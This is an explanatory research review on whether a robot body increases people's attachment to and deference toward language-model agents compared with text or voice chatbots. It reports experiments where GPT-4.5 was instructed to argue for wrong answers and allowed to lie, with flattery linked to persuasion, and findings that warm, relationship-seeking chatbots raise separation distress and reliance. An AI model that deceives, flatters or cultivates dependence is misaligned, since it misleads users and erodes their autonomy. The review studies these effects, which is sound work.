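# Attachment and deference to humanoid robots compared with text chatbots

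## What attachment and deference are, and how a body might change them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text that a phone can display or a robot can speak. Engineers already build such robots. *From robots to chatbots* (2025), a review of how people interact with artificial agents, mentions the humanoid robot Pepper fitted with a ChatGPT module, and *Botson* (2026) describes a low-cost robot whose replies come from a model running in the cloud. Even when the phone and the robot give the same reply, a person may grow fonder of one than of the other, or follow its suggestions more readily.

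Text chatbots already produce both attachment and deference. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that users often accept a model's output as authoritative when it is factually wrong. We don't yet know what a body adds to either tendency, and the first lifelike humanoids are now on sale to households.

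### Attachment and deference

Attachment here means an emotional bond in which the user seeks the system's company or comfort and is distressed by its loss. Developmental psychologists use a stricter definition. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, use the criteria of Mary Ainsworth, one of the founders of attachment theory. For Ainsworth, an affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally, is directed at one particular partner, makes the person want to stay near, and causes distress when something breaks it off. Bomb-disposal operators who want their own robot repaired, and turn down an identical replacement, show that their bond is with a particular partner. The bond becomes an attachment only if the person also turns to the partner for safety under threat and explores more freely because the partner is there.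 Khan and Blagrove applied these tests to a sample of published robot studies and found none with enough evidence to call the bond an attachment. Several papers with "bonding" in the title had observed people for a single session. Most robot researchers use the looser definition, so "attachment" in their results usually means little more than fondness.

Emotional dependence is attachment that has become hard to give up and that displaces other relationships or ways of coping. Nguyen and colleagues think relying on an AI for comfort becomes a problem when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the user's autonomy. They do not try to define how much comfort is too much.

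Deference means doing or believing something because the system said it. Much of it is sensible, as when a driver follows a satnav through an unfamiliar town, but it becomes overtrust when someone relies on a system more than its reliability warrants. Overtrust is easier to spot than emotional dependence because we can check whether the user went along with the system when it was wrong.

A user may love a robot dog without ever taking its advice, or obey a machine at an airport gate without feeling anything for it. Research on text chatbots also supports treating attachment and deference separately. The LLM-D12, a twelve-item questionnaire about dependency on language models, has one half on decisions ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy") and one on companionship ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). When Tran and colleagues gave it to 386 Spanish-speaking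 users, those who scored high on one half tended to score high on the other, but a statistical model with two separate factors fitted the answers far better than a model with one. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) found the same two factors among 387 Turkish users after dropping one item. The decision half measures deference only roughly, because its items cover relying on a model but not following it when it is wrong.

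Real conversations show a similar split. Nguyen and colleagues coded 114 chats donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They marked emotional dependence, meaning that the user went to the AI itself for comfort, in 16 chats and emotional deference in 13. In one example of deference, a user let the AI decide whether a worry about a partner was "overthinking". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, also separates the two, classifying "You know better than me" as projecting authority and "You're the only one who understands" as attachment.

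There is little evidence on how attachment and deference to robots are related. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon's review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, includes a study by Tanaka and colleagues that bears directly on the question. Sixty adults used a small humanoid that reviewed their driving. The robot had a name for some participants but not for others. Naming it changed neither how attached people felt nor how willingly they accepted its help. Attachment and acceptance were related in only one of the three groups, the one whose robot had no name.

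### From text to a lifelike humanoid

Between a chat window and a machine with artificial skin lie several steps, and each changes something different.

| Form | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Text chatbot | Words only |
| Voice | Tone, pace, spoken turn-taking |
| Screen avatar | A face and gestures, drawn on a display |
| Robot on video | A real machine, but somewhere else |
| Robot in the room | Co-presence: machine and user share a space |
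| Robot that touches | Contact, such as a hug or a held hand |
| Humanoid | A human body plan: head, torso, arms, usually legs |
| Lifelike humanoid | Artificial skin and a face made to pass for human at a glance |

The order is a convenience, and real products don't always follow it. Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, invites stroking but looks nothing like a person, while many humanoids never touch anyone.

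"Embodiment" here means having a physical body in the user's surroundings, which covers the whole lower half of the table. Researchers also use the word more broadly, and designers of screen characters call their creations embodied. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 experiments on the "embodiment hypothesis", the idea that a physical body measurably changes how social interactions go and how people perceive them. Deng and colleagues apply "copresence" to virtual agents and reserve "colocation" for robots, whereas in this report co-presence always means being in the same room. Social presence, by contrast, is the user's feeling of being with another social being, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

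An experiment can show only the effect of what it varies. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared language-model agents that had only a voice with agents that also had a virtual human on screen. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the figure added. The paper calls this an embodiment effect, but it tested avatars, so the result has no bearing on robots. Someone who compares a chatbot on a phone with Pepper in a laboratory changes the voice, the body, the co-presence and the human shape all at once, and cannot tell which of them made the difference. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, separated co-presence from having a body by comparing robots in the room with the same robots on video and with virtual characters, and concluded that co-presence mattered more.

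### Why a body might matter, in either direction

Text alone can lead people to feel close to a chatbot and trust it. Across more than 2,000 interactions with language models, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found that a model's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted both how close people felt to it and how much they trusted it. The usual explanation is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Programmers have known a version of it since the 1960s as the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose users read understanding into simple scripted replies. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that people may react this way even when they know the speaker is a machine.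 A body therefore builds on a response that text already evokes, and it may add less than intuition suggests.

One argument that a body adds something is that it gives a robot more ways to interact. Deng and colleagues list distance, gaze and gesture: a robot can come closer, look at the user and point. Khan and Blagrove stress shared space. A robot and a person can attend to the same cup on the same table, which a character on a screen cannot do, and they think this matters even without touch. Touch adds channels that screens lack. In people and animals, a partner's contact can steady heart rate and dull pain. Khan and Blagrove use this to make a testable prediction that a text model, a virtual character and a robot that cannot touch should all calm the user's body in the same ways, and only a robot capable of responsive contact should differ. If they are right, much of what people attribute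 to embodiment comes from touch.

A robot's owner has to charge it, repair it and find a place for it, which may also affect attachment. In an experiment by Hiolle and colleagues that Mitchell and Jeon review, people gave more care to a robot dog that kept soliciting attention than to an independent one, and enjoyed it more. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found higher attachment when the robot looked after the person than when the person looked after the robot. Mollen and colleagues left BlockBot, a 12-centimetre cube with a smiley face that neither moved nor spoke, with 14 adults for about six weeks. Some named it and grew attached, apparently just because it was around. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a smiley face on a phone would have had the same effect.

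People already close to an AI expect a body to strengthen their attachment. In interviews for *If I Can See You* (2026), on virtual bodies placed in the user's own space, one participant thought a body might strengthen an existing attachment until it became exclusive, but would not affect their use of another AI for practical help, such as thesis advice. These are guesses, but they suggest that a body would mainly affect attachment.

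It is less obvious why a body would make people more deferential. Refusing a robot in the same room may feel ruder than closing a chat window. Gaze and gesture can also make an agent seem more trustworthy, and some designers want this effect. *Botson* starts from the complaint that people trust and use AI too little. But in the thought experiment of one model in two devices, the robot is no more reliable than the phone app on questions of fact. Any trust the body adds is therefore unearned, unless users trusted the app too little. *Botson* assumes they did, but the findings that Tran and colleagues cite suggest that many did not.

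Some mechanisms favour the phone. Robot bodies are clumsy, and in a study of children that Khan and Blagrove discuss, most of those who called the robot an "acquaintance" or a "stranger" had seen it malfunction. Bodies can also be eerie. The "uncanny valley" is the drop in liking when a figure looks almost human, and it is a greater risk for lifelike humanoids than for any other form in the table.

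Text chat is also more private, or at least feels that way. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that text removes facial expressions, gaze and the sense of being judged, which makes users more comfortable and more willing to confide. If so, giving the chatbot a face could reduce both disclosure and trust. A phone can also be used at any hour, including away from home. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers who use companion chatbots, describes the bot as an "always available" entry point for disclosure and support. A robot that stays in the living room is less available, though its manufacturer could put the same character on the owner's phone.

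### How to read the evidence

Subjective measures record what people report in questionnaires and interviews. Objective measures record what people do, such as how long they hold the robot or whether they follow it when it is wrong. All 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review used subjective measures, and only nine also used objective ones. Takada and colleagues compared questionnaires from 259 owners of the Japanese companion robot LOVOT with the robots' activity logs, and found that hugging in particular correlated with how attached the owners said they were. But affectionate language is weak evidence of attachment by itself, since people also give names and genders to robotic vacuum cleaners, as Khan and Blagrove point out. The difference between the two kinds of measure matters more for deference, because a person can rate a robot as untrustworthy and still do what it says. To observe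 overtrust, an experimenter has to make the robot err and see whether people still follow it.

Effect sizes put results on a common scale. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. In Tran and colleagues' data the squared correlation between the decision half and the companionship half was 0.32, which makes r about 0.57. That is large for psychology, and it still leaves two thirds of the variation unshared. For a difference between two groups the usual measure is d:

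d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

The trust ratings for voice and avatar above differed by 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so d is roughly 0.28 in favour of the voice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the voice condition would be higher than a random one from the avatar condition about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the conditions did not differ. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, while the equivalent thresholds for r are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so this result corresponds to an r of about 0.14. Readers who confuse d with r will misjudge the size of an effect by a factor of two or more.

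Neither number shows how certain a result is, and a small experiment can produce a large d by chance. A meta-analysis deals with this by averaging the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. Li's survey of 33 experiments only counts how many results pointed each way, so it is not a meta-analysis and doesn't show how large the advantage of presence was. Even in a meta-analysis, an average across toy dogs, talking heads and full-sized humanoids may not be accurate for any of them.

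A study's length also affects what it can show. Sixteen of Mitchell and Jeon's 30 studies finished within a day. Interest in a new robot tends to fade after a few weeks, so a short study measures people's reactions when they are most enthusiastic and may overstate how much they will like the robot in a year. It can also miss attachment, which shows in persistence and in distress at loss, because attachment has had no time to form. Short experiments are better suited to studying deference, since a person can follow a wrong instruction in the first five minutes.

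## Text and voice chatbots: the four-week trial and what it set as a baseline

A chatbot with a voice is one step closer to a humanoid robot. If a more human channel is enough to make people dependent, the effect should begin to show when the same chatbot talks instead of typing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week test of this, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

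### What voice did

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned some people to have personal conversations, for example about their memories, and others to ask practical questions on subjects such as money, while the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (roughly, excessive or compulsive use).

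Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, so the groups should have started out, on average, equally lonely and equally fond of chatbots, and differences in their outcomes can be attributed to the assignment. OpenAI's summary of the trial reported that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues found that neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising. Text looked slightly worse than voice, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

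Conversation topic came closest to affecting dependence, with people who had personal conversations ending up slightly less dependent on the chatbot (β = −0.09, p = 0.05). This is weak evidence, because there were sixteen comparisons (two voices with text and two topics with free conversation, each on four outcomes), and about one of them would reach p = 0.05 by chance alone.

A null result rules out only the effects that a trial is large enough to detect. If each of the three modes had about 327 people, the standard error of a difference between two of them, in standard deviations, was roughly

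SE(d) ≈ √(2/327) ≈ 0.08

and a simple comparison would pick up a true difference of d = 0.22 about four times in five. Adjusting for people's scores at the start makes the test more sensitive than that. So voice probably has no large effect on the average user within a month, but it could still have a small one.

### What heavy use did, and why it is harder to interpret

The trial became known for a different finding. In its summary of the earlier results, the MIT Media Lab wrote that voice went with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day. But participants, not the researchers, decided how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot for longer because of it, so longer use could go with loneliness without causing it.

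Voice could also change who becomes a heavy user. If it bored people who want information and held the interest of people who want company, heavy voice users would look lonelier than heavy text users even if voice had harmed no one. Random assignment doesn't make these groups comparable, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot after the trial began.

The same problem affects the link between heavy use and dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that also analysed data from ordinary ChatGPT users, found that very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, both in that data and in the trial. Because the pattern appeared in both, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But people who feel dependent on something also use it more, so the correlation doesn't establish which came first. OpenAI also reported more dependence with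 non-personal conversations, especially among heavy users, which suggests that people can come to depend on a chatbot without confiding in it.

Averages may hide a small group who react strongly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, a few users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. According to The Decoder, text users generally showed more emotion in their conversations than voice users did, but a small group of frequent voice users were more likely to call ChatGPT a "friend". Because these users had chosen voice themselves, hearing the chatbot may have deepened the bond, or people who already felt close to it may have preferred voice. Buyers of companion robots may well resemble this group more than the average participant in the trial.

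*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which AI companions appeared to improve users' mental health and harm their offline relationships. Both effects appeared stronger in augmented reality, which is one hint that a visible companion has stronger effects than text. Augmented reality adds images to the user's view of the room, so the finding concerns avatars, not robots.

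### Changing the chatbot's personality

The strongest causal evidence on attachment to text chatbots comes from a larger trial that kept the channel constant and varied the chatbot's personality. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census profile. Every weekday for four weeks, the participants chatted for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one.

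To set the personality, the researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which covers humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user. While the model is writing, the software adds a multiple of the vector to its internal state:

h′ = h + λv

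Here h is the original state, v is the vector and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the model is at its warmest, at 0 it behaves normally, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Participants can't easily undo the effect by asking the model to behave differently, as they might if the personality came from a written prompt.

Kirk and colleagues then compared the warm versions with the cold ones. On 100-point scales, warmth raised the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points, "separation distress" (sadness when conversations ended) by 6.0, and the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8. These effects are modest but causal, and they came from text alone.

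In the first session people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The paper borrows a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, and classifies 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. One more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. These diverging trends over four weeks fall far short of clinical addiction, but they are what one would expect to see early on if a dependence were forming.

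Warmth also did not measurably improve people's lives. Its estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval is narrow enough to rule out even a small average benefit or harm over the month.

Attachment peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved like their own model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots had moved well towards the level that produces the most attachment.

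The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. Reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. People who talked about emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on it than people who debated UK policy, and the gap grew over the month. Warmth added only 2.7 points, and letting the model remember earlier chats changed little. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations went with slightly less dependence. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result here, because the two trials measured different things and the MIT and OpenAI trial compared personal talk with free conversation instead of politics. It remains unsettled whether confiding in a chatbot makes people more dependent on it.

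Most of these results are questionnaire scores, but Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by offering people a chance at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. About 44% accepted, and they reported far more separation distress than those who declined (65.6 against 35.9). Warm versions on average drew no more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because people with the very coldest version also said goodbye often. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high for people who had talked to the AI for a month as for people in a separate study who had talked to it once. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this difference is only suggestive.

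A comparison between a robot and a chatbot on a phone needs to give both the same personality, because a slightly warmer script could raise attachment to the robot by several points even if its body had no effect.

### Loneliness, and people who choose companions

Attachment would be less worrying if the chatbot relieved loneliness. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether one does with 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen stranger, or wrote a short journal entry. 404 Media reported that only texting a person had a significant effect. The result is causal, though two weeks is a short time to relieve loneliness.

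Longer studies have followed people who decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the student experiment, surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. Chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in social connection, which is a more stable trait. Knowing which change came first helps but doesn't settle the cause, because something else, such as a divorce, could lead someone to a chatbot in March and leave them isolated in July.

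Users of dedicated companion apps are an even more self-selected group. In the donated Replika and Character.AI chats, Nguyen and colleagues found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and evidence of harm in 10.5% of conversations. The donors had chosen a companion app, answered a survey about it and agreed to share their chats, which only 167 of the 303 people surveyed did. Their chats show what dependence looks like, including in people who may react as strongly as the users who grieved when the app Soulmate shut down, but they can't establish how common it is or whether the app caused it. Using AI for companionship is less frequent in the general population. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants before the trial, 8% were using AI for companionship or emotional support every week, and most of those who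 used it this way at all used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on deference to wrong advice. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their minds.

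In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of people whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's.

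| Last question | Feedback after each answer? | Adviser right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount the bad adviser, although not completely, but four wrong answers in a row made no difference to people who got none. The bottom two rows come from the third experiment, which had 420 participants and assigned feedback at random. Its last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. An adviser that had been wrong every time still led 48% of them to abandon the right answer. The gap between 48% and 38% is not significant, and with only 39 to 61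 people in each group, the percentages are rough.

Jones and colleagues estimated how many of the unsure participants would have switched anyway by assuming that someone with confidence c switches by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. Confidence averaged about 21% on those questions, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The same formula gives only 2.5% for people who were 95% sure. Against these baselines, persuading 48% of confident people is a more striking result than persuading 61% of unsure people.

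People followed the adviser readily from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. The conversations also made them much more confident but no more accurate. In the first experiment, confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

People's opinions of the adviser did not reliably predict whether they followed it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants noticed that the bad adviser made more mistakes, rating the frequency of its errors at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the good adviser, but they followed both equally often. A trust questionnaire would therefore have overestimated their caution.

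Two further comparisons bear on whether a more human channel would increase deference. In the third experiment, a conversation persuaded people 42% of the time, while a one-line hint giving the same answer persuaded them only 17% of the time. The arguments in the conversation could explain this difference without any feeling of company. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. If seeming human were the main source of deference, people should have followed the human advisers more often. But the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well than the model.

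These percentages are probably near the upper limit for text. The participants were mostly psychology undergraduates answering quiz questions with little at stake, and the model was instructed to persuade them and allowed to lie. An ordinary assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake may not argue for it as hard. But people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right, so the no-feedback rows are closer to everyday use.

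### Flattery and warmth

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with advisers' success in their experiments. This is a correlation, because flattery was not assigned at random. Advisers might flatter people who are already starting to agree.

Kadambi and colleagues did assign a related quality. In one half of their study, 58 people talked to a chatbot whose warmth and competence the researchers set at low, medium or high. Raising warmth from low to high increased trust by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, with no further gain between medium and high. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points. The chatbot also seemed more human by 1.3 points when warmth rose from low to high, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. A chatbot can therefore come to seem much more human while gaining only a little trust.

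Warm answers aren't necessarily flattering, and trust ratings don't measure whether people follow bad advice. Still, the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern. People rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones but relied on them slightly more. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that chatbots may have become so agreeable because developers often train models on the preferences people express after a single conversation. Warmth is most appealing at that point, so this training may select for a quality that users would value less a month later.

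### What a robot would have to exceed

The baseline for a humanoid robot's effect on attachment is the same model speaking from a phone, with the same personality, for at least four weeks. Voice did not clearly increase dependence compared with text, so a clear increase from a body would be a new finding. Judging by the personality trial, a body that raised separation distress by less than six points out of 100 would matter less than the choice between a warm script and a cold one.

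For deference, the text baseline is so high that some tests could not detect a robot's effect. When people were unsure and got no feedback, 89% deferred to a text adviser that had always been wrong, which leaves almost no room for a robot to increase deference. There is more room on questions people were confident about, where 48% deferred to the same kind of adviser without feedback and 21% with it. A robot would have to exceed those figures using the same arguments.

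## One language model delivered as a text chatbot and as a desk robot

The simplest way to find out what a body adds is to keep the language model the same and change only the device. Most such comparisons last an hour or less, but in a University of Southern California (USC) study, students used one model over 15 days, either as a text chatbot or as a small robot on their desk. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports how the students' mental health changed, and a second paper analyses what the students wrote.

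The students were practising cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Therapists often assign written exercises to do at home, and many patients skip them. The researchers wanted to know whether a talking machine would help.

### The robot, the chatbot and the worksheet

The desk robot, Blossom, has a light grey crocheted cover and is not a humanoid. It costs about $450 to build, including its small computer. While it waited for an answer, its head rose and fell slowly as if it were breathing, and while it spoke, its head tilted from side to side. One student described it as "like a friend or a pet".

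GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote the replies under an instruction to act as a therapist. It also screened each reply for problematic advice. Students could choose an exercise for challenging distorted thoughts or one for finding ways to cope with a problem.

A second group used the same model on the same web page without the robot, and a third filled in ordinary CBT worksheets online. Everyone typed their answers, but the robot read its replies aloud before they appeared on the screen. Sessions were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the other seven, and students received their $150 even if they skipped every optional session. Of the 42 students who started, 38 finished.

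The researchers excluded anyone whose screening questionnaire indicated moderately severe or severe depression. This was a sensible precaution with an untested system, but the results therefore provide little evidence about the people for whom emotional dependence might matter most.

### Distress and anxiety

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
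| Fall in distress score over 15 days | 8.8 | 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Anxiety score before sessions, at the start | 66.4 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| Compulsory days with a significant fall in anxiety | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Optional days used, out of 7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

General distress, measured with a 45-item questionnaire, fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. These tests compared each group with its own starting point, not with the other groups, so they don't show that the robot reduced distress more than the chatbot did, or that its body made the difference.

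The published confidence intervals allow a rough direct comparison. Distress fell 7.1 points more with the robot than with the chatbot. The standard errors of the two falls were about 3.9 and 5.9, so the standard error of the difference was

√(3.9² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.1

and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 22 points. The robot may have helped much more than the chatbot, or somewhat less.

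The worksheet results are also evidence against a special role for the robot. Distress fell twice as much with the worksheet, a static form, as with Blossom, so people did not need company of any kind to feel better. They may not have needed the exercises either. Every group did them, and the study took place in the last two weeks of the semester, when students' stress could have changed for other reasons.

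The robot reduced anxiety within sessions no more than the chatbot did, once Kian and colleagues adjusted for how anxious people were beforehand. Robot users finished sessions 6.3 points less anxious than worksheet users, and chatbot users 6.7 points less. Without that adjustment, the robot had the better results, with significant falls in anxiety on five of the eight days, but the chatbot users had started out much less anxious and so had less room to improve. Kian and colleagues do not describe the assignment to groups as random, and even random assignment often produces uneven groups of this size. They also suggest that the robot may have raised anxiety before sessions, since several students were nervous about using it on the first day.

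Physical robots may reduce loneliness in older people somewhat more than agents without a body, according to an exploratory comparison in the meta-analysis *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*. But the robots were tested in different studies from the chatbots and voice assistants, so the people, the conversations and the length of use may also have differed.

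### What the students disclosed

The clearest difference between robot and chatbot appeared in the conversations. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had four trained undergraduates label every reply from the 14 robot users and 12 chatbot users. The annotators rated a reply high in "evaluative intimacy" if it revealed feelings, opinions or judgements rather than facts about the student's life, and they also judged whether the student was actively engaged in the exercise.

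| Share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intimate feelings and opinions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

To compare the groups, we can subtract the chatbot group's change from the robot group's:

(42 − 27) − (12 − 20) = 15 + 8 = 23 percentage points

The same calculation for engagement gives a difference of 16 points. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03). The robot had no significant effect on how many personal facts people disclosed.

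This result deserves more weight than the distress result because it directly compares the robot with the chatbot. The 23-point difference is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points, calculated from the test statistic. A typical conversation had about 12 turns, so one extra heartfelt reply could move a student's score for the day by eight points or more. Annotators agreed on evaluative intimacy about 80% of the time.

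The analysis also uses only each student's first and last days with the agent. Because sessions became optional after day 8, some students' last day may have come a week later than others'. The robot users were more anxious from the start, so they may simply have had more to confide once they felt comfortable.

About a third of the 23 points comes from chatbot users disclosing less over time, which could mean they got bored with the chatbot. Two weeks may be too short for the robot's novelty to wear off in the same way. A study lasting several months could show whether robot users keep opening up or also start to disclose less.

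Kian and colleagues count disclosure as a benefit, because patients who talk openly about their feelings tend to get more out of therapy. Disclosure is different from attachment, since a person can tell a doctor something very private and feel no distress when the appointment ends. It may still be an early step towards attachment to a machine, because disclosure helps people form close relationships with each other. However, neither USC paper measured whether students missed Blossom when the researchers took it away.

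The optional week offers a better clue, because attached users should return to the system even when nobody requires them to. Chatbot users came back on 3.7 days on average and robot users on 2.1. The difference among the three groups was not significant, but the results don't support the idea that the robot was harder to stop using. The interviews alone would have suggested that robot users practised more, because they spoke more warmly about daily sessions and some said that seeing Blossom on the desk reminded them to practise.

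### Separating the body from the voice

Blossom added a voice, movement and a physical object in the room, and members of the research team helped to set it up in students' homes. The study did not include a plain speaker with the same voice, which would have shown how much of the effect came from hearing the replies. The extra disclosure therefore can't be attributed to the body. The four-week trial found no clear effect of voice on dependence, but a voice could still encourage people to share their feelings.

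*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) compared a text chatbot, the humanoid robot Pepper, and the same Pepper hidden behind a black screen, all using a version of GPT-3.5. The hidden robot was the missing control because it had the same voice and software as the visible one, so any difference between the two came from seeing the robot. Each of the 32 participants used all three forms for one type of task: learning to make a drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip, or inventing a story.

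Ratings of how likeable, humanlike, lively and intelligent the agent seemed did not differ significantly among the three forms. People were more satisfied with text than with the hidden robot, and marginally more than with the visible one. The study had too few participants to rule out moderate effects, but it found no sign that a visible humanoid body greatly changes people's opinion of a language model.

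Seeing the robot did make conversation easier. Interruptions, misheard words and other failures were most common with the hidden Pepper, less common with the visible one, and least common with text. When people could see Pepper, they could tell from its arms, head and gaze when it had finished speaking. Some of the body's advantage over voice alone may therefore be practical, and a better voice system, or a light that shows when the robot is listening, might help as much.

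In interviews, people's preferences depended on the task. They tended to favour the robot for making drinks, where their hands were busy, and for haggling, where they wanted rapport. For packing and storytelling they preferred text, which was faster and left a record. Four people felt uncomfortable inventing a story in front of the robot. One said that text involved "no accountability", whereas being looked at was embarrassing.

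This embarrassment seems to conflict with the finding that students confided more in Blossom. One possible reason for the difference is that the USC students typed. The researchers chose typing partly because speech recognition handled some accents badly, and partly so that nobody could overhear. Another possible reason is that Pepper has a face and looks at the user, while Blossom is closer to a soft toy. People may tell a household robot that listens to speech less than the USC result suggests, because speaking is less private than typing, especially in a shared home.

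In a third study, *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) reanalysed three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each person answered personal questions from a human, the small humanoid robot NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. A hidden human operator ran both machines from a script, so no language model was involved. Software sorted the answers into themes, such as money worries or family relationships, and the mix of themes did not differ significantly between listeners. People also expressed themselves in similar ways to all three.

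The result is less surprising given that the researchers chose the questions. Someone asked about student finances will talk about money whoever is asking. Chiang and colleagues also examined what people talked about and how they worded it, but not how intimate it was. Still, their finding is broadly consistent with the USC data from the first day, when the robot and chatbot groups were only seven points apart on intimate replies. Most of the eventual gap opened after that. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people disclosed more to a robot over repeated sessions, so a single meeting may be too short to show how a robot's body affects disclosure.

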